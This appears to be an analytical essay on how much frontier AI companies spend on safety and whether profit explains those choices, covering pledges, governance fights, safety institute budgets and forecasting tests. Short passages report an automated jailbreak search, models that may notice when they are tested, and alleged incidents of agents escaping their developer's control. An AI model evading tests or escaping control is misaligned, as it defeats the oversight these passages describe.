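The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it for research and development. A similar split at Anthropic would suggest the bottom row, but Anthropic's sales have grown so fast that serving customers probably takes a larger share of its compute now. The middle row implies about $540 million a year.

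These estimates leave out salaries. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and Scripps News reported that it is moving technical staff to safety work during its six-week training delay. If it moved 150 people, just under 3% of the workforce, and each cost the company $1 million a year, the transfer would cost about $17 million for the six weeks, or $150 million for a full year.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU-hours on one narrow activity, an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. The hours are for an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, the search would have cost about $1 million. If one H100 does the work of three A100s, a site with 100,000 H100s, the minimum for a large European gigafactory, could finish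 the search in under two and a half hours.

OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to the capefearadvisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on a leaked financial statement. The jailbreak search's cost would be 0.003% of that. But the search was only one part of the safety work on GPT-5.6, and its cost excludes human testers, outside experts, the filters themselves and the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

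The filters probably also reduced revenue, a loss that appears in no budget. OpenAI wrote that its cyber safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and that this can create friction for harmless users. Some of those users presumably give up or switch to a competitor. OpenAI reduced the loss by letting users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

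Google DeepMind has disclosed less about what it spends on safety. Its AGI safety and alignment team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, but gave no budget. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related policy and other non-technical work. Such counts depend on how one defines safety, including whether it covers training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes.

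These figures exclude delay, which could be the largest cost. The six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run might cost the company about $50 million to $1.9 billion in sales, and the upper part of that range exceeds a year's spending on safety compute.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In the best-known promise about safety spending, OpenAI said in July 2023 that it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. A new "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, would use the compute over four years.

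OpenAI's promise to give the team 20% of its compute covered only what it had in mid-2023, and AI companies' computing power was growing fast. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, the promised compute would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would get its share at once or gradually.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of compute it had been promised and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had become a critic of the company, estimated that the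 number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

OpenAI probably put products ahead of its team researching how to control a future superintelligence, but it kept spending on other safety work, including the tests and filters that each new product needed. A firm guided by profit would cut the superintelligence research first, because it does little for this year's sales.

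### Who pays for safety when clients resell a model

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much safety a purely profit-seeking supply chain of this kind would buy. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing client firms. The chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and in the main version of the model the travel agency bears the cost, in fines or lost reputation, while the provider bears none directly. They act in this order:

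1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model.
2. The provider and each client bargain over the access fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The clients compete for customers.

Everyone looks ahead, so the reasoning runs backwards from the last step. A client's accident costs per unit sold are

b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety training and k the client's own. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general training suits a client's particular task less well than the client's own data. The penalty for unsafe behaviour is b, and β sets how quickly training reduces it.

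A client adds training until the next piece of data costs as much as it saves. It aims for the same total safety (k + n^ρ) whatever the provider has done, so it adds less training if the provider has done more.

Competition leads clients to set that target higher than they would together. Lower accident costs let a travel agency win bookings from its competitors, but the group gains nothing when a booking moves from one agency to another. For five clients selling fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical), with β = 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that when a client cuts its costs, its own profit rises 2.33 times as much as the five clients' joint profit. Under the same formulas, each client aims for 53% more safety than would maximise that joint profit. However, consumers gain from the resulting lower prices, and when this gain is counted along with profits, the clients'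 target is about 3% too low.

The provider, by contrast, does too little safety training. Its training makes the model safer for all five clients at once, but it has already paid for that training when it bargains over fees, and each client gives up only part of its gain in fees. With half the bargaining power, a flat subscription fee and ρ at 0.5, the provider does about a quarter of the training that would maximise joint profit. If it charges by the token, as the big AI companies mostly do for developers, that falls to about 18%. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but they bargain separately.

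In this example the finished products are no less safe, because each client makes up the difference. But safety costs more, because five firms each pay for work that one could have done for all of them. The products can be less safe than is best for the industry when the clients rely entirely on the provider and the provider has little bargaining power.

Tsoy's model covers frequent, fairly small errors that more data can reduce and that clients will pay to avoid. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. A travel agency has no reason to pay a higher fee for an AI model that is less likely to help someone attack a power grid. Tsoy's model therefore gives a profit-based reason for work on reliability, but it does not predict spending on catastrophic risk, which would best reveal a non-economic objective.

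### How much would be worth spending

In a 2025 working paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much the United States should spend to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. He used the Covid-19 pandemic as a comparison. The country gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in reduced activity to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would usually be justified, even for people who place no value on future generations.

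The argument depends on what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. US agencies use a value of roughly $10 million per life saved, which implies that a person would pay $100,000, more than GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of dying. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so spending 1% of it would cost $300 billion a year, or $3 trillion over ten years. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3,400 trillion, so the spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.09 percentage points.

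The weakest part of the case is the assumption that money can buy that reduction. The best amount to spend on safety research is close to zero if the research doesn't work, and may also be small if it works very well. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, and warned that models may notice when they are being tested, which limits what anyone can learn from a test. The $10 million figure is also doubtful here, because economists derive it largely from the extra pay that people accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Nobody knows whether it applies to the death of everyone at once.

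A practical objection is also that the field couldn't absorb the money quickly. Dividing $300 billion a year among the 1,100 people McAleese counts would give each over $270 million. However, slowing AI development would also count as spending in Jones's sense, as the lockdowns did.

Even allowing for these doubts, safety spending is far below Jones's minimum. Anthropic spends perhaps half a billion dollars a year on safety compute. If all the other frontier companies together spent ten times as much, the total would still be about 2% of that minimum.

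Profit-based models predict such a gap. Removing a 1% chance of human extinction would be worth $13 billion to the shareholders of a company valued at $1.3 trillion, roughly where Anthropic's shares had settled by late November. Removing the same risk would be worth $34 trillion to Americans, at $10 million per life. Without other motives or legal pressure, the company would therefore take into account only about 0.04% of the harm. A company seeking to protect its own value might spend a great deal on safety by its own standards but still far too little by Jones's.

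### Safety institutes' budgets

Governments could make up some of the difference, but the safety institutes they have founded are small. The table compares the institutes' average annual funding with the average annual public funding for promoting AI.

| Country | Safety institute, per year | AI promotion, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £66 million (2025) | £500 million for the government's AI action plan | 13% |
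| Canada | C$10 million (2024 budget) | C$400 million for computing power | 2.5% |
| US | up to $10 million (fiscal 2024) | about $3 billion for civilian AI research | 0.3% |

These ratios are rough because some British promotion money may overlap with the institute's funding, and some American research money goes to making AI safer. The EU has no separate institute of this kind. Its AI Office supervises the most capable models, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with assessing their risks. By comparison, public money for gigafactories is up to €10 billion.

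Testing a model is also much cheaper than building a data centre, so a low ratio doesn't prove that a government cares little about safety. The British institute has used its £66 million to build one of the strongest testing teams outside the companies, as its work on Mythos Preview showed.

Changes of government affected the purposes of AI safety institutes more clearly than their budgets. A Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023. Labour kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

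The US AI Safety Institute had less political support. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. The Biden administration asked for about $48 million for the following year, but Congress mostly extended the old budget instead of passing a full new one. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models for cyber and biological risks, so the change was smaller than his language suggested.

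The centre's budget is a poor guide to what the US government will give up for security. Lutnick's order to Anthropic a year after the renaming may have cost the company $230 million in sales, 23 times the institute's 2024 funding. The National Security Agency, whose spending is secret, also does some of the government's testing. Officials can also improve safety considerably without paying for it, by making companies test their own models or wait.

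The benefit to national income alone can easily justify public spending on this scale. The British institute covers its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of a £66 billion cyber disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It also does some of the companies' testing for them, and a company that expects free help from the state may do less itself, much as Tsoy's clients do less when the provider has already trained the model well.

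### Whether profit explains the amounts

Suppose Anthropic's safety work costs $1 billion a year, which is the middle estimate for compute roughly doubled to allow for staff. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, its shareholders break even if that work reduces the annual chance of losing the company by 1 in 1,300. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at over 10%, or about 1% a year. If he is right, shareholders would break even if the work eliminated about a thirteenth of that risk, without counting any benefit from avoiding lawsuits, bans or lost customers.

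On those numbers, Anthropic spends no more on safety than profit would justify, and may well spend less. The company told investors that it has to divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety, but Mowshowitz notes that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a lack of cash doesn't explain its spending. Chips and skilled people are scarcer than cash. A chip used for alignment research can't train the next model or serve a customer, so Anthropic may give up much more by using it this way than it paid for the chip, and $1 billion may understate the total.

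The calculation also uses the average effect of safety spending, but a firm deciding whether to spend more needs to know the effect of the next dollar. If Anthropic has already funded its best safety projects, it could be spending the amount that maximises profit, even though the whole programme is worth far more than it costs. Nobody inside or outside the companies has measured the effect of an additional dollar.

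Comparing companies would help if they all used the same definitions. Anthropic has encouraged its competitors to publish similar measurements, but without equivalent figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, we can't tell whether Anthropic's 6% is high or low for the industry. It is well below what Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers recommended in 2023, which was that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They were recommending what society needs, so their figure is of little use for predicting what a profit-seeking firm would choose.

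A breakdown of the 6% would be more informative than a larger total. Customers pay for reliability, and regulators and insurers notice misuse filters. Few of them would notice if Anthropic stopped studying how to control models that don't exist yet, and competitors can use whatever it publishes. If a company kept increasing its spending on this research while short of chips, profit would be a less likely motive. But if the company believed such models were only a year or two away, even this research would be product development.

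## The forecast that investors would force profit-seeking

A company can keep funding safety research that attracts no customers only as long as its investors tolerate it. By the spring of 2025, two groups of writers had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would end up pursuing profit, whatever their charters said. Both groups wrote before the outcome of OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's actions in 2026 were known, so the predictions can be tested against those events.

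### The leverage argument

Some AI safety advocates argued by January 2025 that only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Their reasoning had three steps:

1. Training frontier models takes more money than anyone except large technology companies and big investors can supply.
2. These backers will pay only if the company seems to be pursuing maximum profit, because they could fund a less cautious rival or their own laboratory instead.
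3. A company that does more for safety than customers and liability law demand will therefore lose its money and chips, and a rival will take its place.

If the forecast is right, charters, nonprofit boards and voluntary safety policies last only until they start to reduce profits. Its advocates accepted that safety work often improves a product, so they did not expect companies to abandon it altogether.

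The argument fails if a company knowingly gives up a large profit, keeps its backers and stays at the frontier. Its supporters need to define "large" in advance. Otherwise they can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the sacrifice must have been profitable somehow or that the commitment hasn't reduced profits yet.

### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the way listed companies shed their social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose shares in a clean company trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting offers $110. One shareholder would pay $1,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. But with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, holding out is worth only a tenth of a cent to her, while selling gains her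 $10 a share. She sells, and so do the others. Managers who expect such a bid may start polluting first to keep their jobs.

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies that had already limited their shareholders' power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they should have guarded instead against employees and suppliers of computing power, whom it calls "superstakeholders". The companies had paid both groups partly in shares or rights to future profits, which gave them a reason to want more profit, and either group could cripple a company by leaving.

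The article's main evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman. Many employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft promised all of them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. The employees had a lot of money at stake. While Altman was out, outside investors had considered valuing the equity at zero. A share sale that closed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The article describes its account of the employees' motives as speculative. They may also have acted because they liked Altman or thought the board had behaved badly.

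The forecast of amoral drift has no deadline, so it is hard to refute. But the superstakeholder explanation would fail if employees and suppliers with large stakes accepted or demanded a costly commitment. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, which is some evidence that employees do this.

Anthropic has since listed its shares, but a hostile bidder could buy every public share and still not outvote the founders, so Hart and Zingales's original explanation may not apply.

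### OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI raised $137 million in cash donations as a nonprofit, according to OpenAI (2024), before it decided it needed far more money for computing power. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, for some at 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would receive anything above the cap.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and have a new public benefit corporation run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", which is close to what the leverage argument predicts. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, reportedly made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring (SiliconANGLE,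 *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake*, 2025).

The plan also needed the consent of two state attorneys general, who supervise charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had opened a review in October 2024 and worked with Rob Bonta of California, where it is based. OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to pressure from Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025.

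The advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the original plan, compared the three structures in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025):

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | yes | no | only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | over management | none | appoints the directors and can halt releases |
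| Nonprofit's stake | about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | about $30 billion, by press reports | 26% (about $130 billion), plus a warrant |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | yes | no | no, apart from safety decisions |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A warrant is a right to receive more shares later.)

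The most important concession concerns safety. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

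A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion. The stake under discussion in January 2025 was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used, and would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion in October. The other shareholders therefore gave up roughly $35 billion to $85 billion more than they would have under the reported plan. In return they got rid of the profit cap, whose value OpenAI has not disclosed. The attorneys general may not be solely responsible for the larger stake, because Elon Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025 had made a $30 billion valuation hard to defend.

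The leverage argument correctly predicted what OpenAI would propose, but not the result. Investors got ordinary shares without a cap, and they invested even though a nonprofit still appoints the board and can stop a product, so they evidently needed less control than OpenAI had suggested. The advocates had also claimed that governments can't enforce the public's wishes through a company's structure, but Jennings and Bonta did so, at least on paper. OpenAI's retreat isn't evidence of a non-economic objective, though. A lawsuit from either state could have blocked the conversion and put SoftBank's money at risk, so a company that cared only about profit would probably have conceded too.

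Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from autumn 2026, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not also serve on the company's board, the minimum OpenAI had promised. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year.

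The nonprofit has a reason to favour speed, because its warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires average growth of about 17% a year. The conversion has therefore given the nonprofit incentives somewhat like those of the superstakeholders it is supposed to resist.

Courts have not settled whether OpenAI kept to its mission. Musk asked a court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust (Fortune, 2026). The judge dismissed his claims in May 2026 after an advisory jury found that he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

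On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on intervening when its models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If Bonta is right, the nonprofit's new powers did not prevent the kind of drift the Harvard Law Review predicted.

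### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's promise was voluntary, so no attorney general could stop the company from withdrawing it. Since 2023 Anthropic had published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy listed capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not keep the risk acceptable, but it had reserved the right to revise the policy, particularly if other developers did not make similar commitments.

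On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company had basically given up on hard commitments, though he thought withdrawing them openly was more honest than breaking them quietly.

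Anthropic blamed its competitors rather than its investors. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, it argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

According to the leverage argument, companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, and Anthropic did. But Anthropic's explanation does not show that investors, employees or suppliers asked for the change. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a company that slows down on its own often achieves little, so a company that cared only about safety could have given the same reason for the change as one that cared only about profit.

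The timing is suspicious because Amodei later wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. A company about to finish its most dangerous model has an obvious reason to drop a promise that might stop it. But Anthropic then kept that model off general sale, though no pledge required it to.

On the day Anthropic published the new policy, Hegseth set a deadline for the company to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei refused them two days later. The new policy fits the leverage argument, but the refusal doesn't.

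A narrower version of the argument can explain both decisions. Refusing the Pentagon might have cost Anthropic about a sixth of its annual revenue in a bad case, but the company would have stayed at the frontier. A pause of unknown length could have let competitors overtake it, which would have removed most of its value to investors. Investors may therefore tolerate lost revenue as long as the company stays at the frontier. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November doesn't contradict this, since it probably reduced the company's lead only slightly. A better test would be a pause that left Anthropic a full generation of models behind. If investors kept financing the company after that, the narrower version would be wrong too.

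### The direction of the errors

The table applies the short-run profit account to OpenAI's conversion, Anthropic's pledge and nine other decisions. "Too commercial" means the account predicted more selling or investor control than occurred.

| Case | Prediction | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conversion | nonprofit loses control | nonprofit keeps a safety veto | too commercial |
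| Anthropic's pause pledge | dropped | dropped | none |
| OpenAI's 20% compute pledge | not honoured | reportedly not honoured | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | general sale | selected users only | too commercial |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | released as planned | held back | too commercial |
| Chinese-owned customers | Anthropic keeps them | Anthropic drops them | too commercial |
| Pentagon's terms, Anthropic | accepts | refuses | too commercial |
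| Pentagon's terms, OpenAI | accepts | accepts | none |
| Meta's Muse Spark | sold, weights closed | weights closed | none |
| Chinese start-ups' best models | sold, weights closed | weights published | too commercial |
| Nvidia's H20 sales to China, autumn 2025 | up to $5 billion | about $50 million | too commercial |

The account was wrong in seven of the 11 cases, always in the same direction. If errors in either direction were equally likely, all seven would fall in the same direction only 1.6% of the time. This is weaker evidence of systematic misprediction than it seems, because the comparison is unfair for two reasons.

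The account nearly always predicts the most commercial option available, so nearly all its errors will be cases where the actual decision was less commercial than predicted. The direction of these errors doesn't show how often the account is wrong, which is what matters to anyone relying on it.

Also, most of these cases attracted attention because somebody refused money. Suppose companies make 100 decisions and turn down a profit in five. If reporters write about all five refusals but only one in ten of the other 95 decisions, about a third of the roughly 15 stories will be about refusals. A reader will think refusals are more than six times as common as they are.

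### How often companies hold a model back

Ordinary launches give a better idea of how common restraint is. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta launched at least 16 notable language models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro
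- **Meta:** Llama 4

Only gpt-oss, which OpenAI postponed by about three weeks, had a publicly announced delay for safety tests. That is one in 16, or 6%. (Meta also put off its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but press reports blamed disappointing performance.)

From April to November 2026 the same companies launched at least 11 more models: Muse Spark, Muse Glimmer, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and four Gemini 4 models. They chose to hold back three on safety grounds: Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 Astra and a Muse model that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed. They therefore held back three of 14 models, or 21%, assuming that the delayed Muse model is not one of the two that Meta launched. GPT-5.6 counts as an ordinary launch because the White House suggested its 13-day wait.

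Both lists probably omit minor launches, which would make the true rates lower. They also omit delays that companies kept private, which would make the true rates higher. Companies rarely announce launch dates far in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether a model released in May was due in March.

Even so, restraint seems to have become more common. If the chance of holding a model back had stayed at one in 16, we would expect about one case among 14 models, with about a 5% chance of three or more. But if the 2026 list is missing another 14 routine launches, that chance rises to about 25%. The three decisions also weren't independent, because OpenAI and Meta both made theirs after the Hugging Face attack.

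These rates measure how well profit predicts launches, but they reveal little about what companies want. A company devoted to its mission would also launch a model that it considered safe and useful. So although the 15 routine launches of 2025 support using a market-based model for forecasting, they are hardly evidence that the firms had no objective besides profit.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives probabilities can also be wrong in both directions, which makes it possible to detect a lean. The usual measure is the Brier score:

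B = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Applied to the 14 models of 2026, with "the company holds it back on safety grounds" as the event, three simple rules do as follows:

| Rule | Probability of a hold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Companies never hold a model back | 0% | 0.21 |
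| The 2025 rate continues | 6% | 0.19 |
| The true 2026 rate, known only afterwards | 21% | 0.17 |

Allowing for occasional restraint improves the forecast slightly. Most of the remaining error comes from not knowing which three models a company will hold back. A theory of non-economic objectives would be useful if it could identify them before their makers announced anything. It would have to give Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra a high probability of being held back, and the Gemini 4 models a low one.

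Nobody can score the leverage argument or amoral drift this way, because neither came with probabilities or dates. A prediction market could supply both. A typical contract pays $1 if a given model is on general sale by 31 March, and its price shows roughly how likely traders think that is. The market would still need a second question about the cause of any delay, since a model can be late because it is dangerous or performs poorly, or because the chips didn't arrive.

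Repeated commercial forecasts are another possible source, though some of them, like Nvidia's zeros for China, are probably omissions rather than predictions.

### The hospital study

Economists have separated profit from mission by comparing how different kinds of organisation respond to the same change in incentives. In a 2000 study, Mark Duggan compared California hospitals owned by for-profit companies, private nonprofits and local governments. In the early 1990s the state began paying hospitals much more if they treated a large share of poor patients. Before then, public hospitals treated many of these patients because private hospitals did not want them.

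Duggan found that nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded about equally to the new money. Both took in the more profitable poor patients and left the others to the public hospitals. If the nonprofits had been pursuing a charitable mission, they would already have been treating the poor at a loss, so the money should have changed their behaviour less than it changed that of the for-profits.

The public hospitals barely responded. Local governments cut their subsidies to a hospital when it received more from the state, so it gained nothing by competing for patients. The weak response therefore doesn't show that public hospitals were more principled.

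Duggan also found that private nonprofits mostly added the extra revenue to their financial reserves instead of spending it on care, and he found no sign that the health of poor patients improved. In a second study, published in 2002, he found that nonprofits responded more strongly to the payments where many nearby hospitals were for-profit. That fits a milder form of the leverage argument, in which competition makes mission-driven organisations behave like profit-seeking ones.

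Duggan's study avoids the problem of observational equivalence by comparing how much each group of hospitals changed when treating the poor became more profitable. He therefore did not have to decide whether a hospital that treated the poor was generous or wanted a good reputation.

### An equivalent test for AI companies

A similar test for AI would need a change that affects the profit from caution at every frontier company at once. A law shielding developers from lawsuits would do, and so would a sudden rise in the price of chips, which makes safety research more expensive. Researchers would then compare companies with a charter mission, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with ordinary corporations such as Google and Meta:

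difference = (change at mission companies) − (change at ordinary companies)

Suppose ordinary companies cut the safety testing of a new model from eight weeks to four after a liability shield takes effect, and mission companies cut theirs from ten weeks to nine. The mission companies' cut is three weeks smaller, which would suggest that they were being careful for reasons other than lawsuits. If both groups cut four weeks, the mission would seem to make no difference to how companies respond to the shield, even though the mission companies still tested for longer.

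The Pentagon demanded the same "any lawful use" clause from its AI suppliers, which allows a crude comparison between them. OpenAI accepted the clause and Anthropic refused it. Both have a charter mission, so the charter alone doesn't explain the difference. With so few companies to compare, the difference could reflect the personalities of the two chief executives.

The small number of companies is the biggest obstacle. Duggan could compare hundreds of hospitals, but with two mission companies and three ordinary ones, there are only ten ways to choose which two form the mission group. Even if both mission companies were more careful than all three of the others, the result would have a one-in-ten chance of arising by luck, which fails the usual 5% test. Two unrelated changes with the same result would reduce that to one in 100, but only if a company's responses to them were independent,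 which is doubtful when the same people are in charge both times.

Researchers would also have to choose the sample before they knew the results. They could include every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power and ask each company to tell its outside evaluators the planned launch date in confidence. The evaluators could later reveal which models were late and the reasons the company recorded at the time. This would capture unannounced delays, as well as announced delays that were really due to late chips.

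Even a perfect comparison between companies would not show that a charter makes a company careful, because founders who care about safety are more likely to adopt one and might have behaved the same way without it. Comparing OpenAI's behaviour before and after its October 2025 conversion would also reveal little about the charter's effect. Although Altman stayed in charge, the company's products, competitors and staff were changing too fast to isolate the effect of the new structure.
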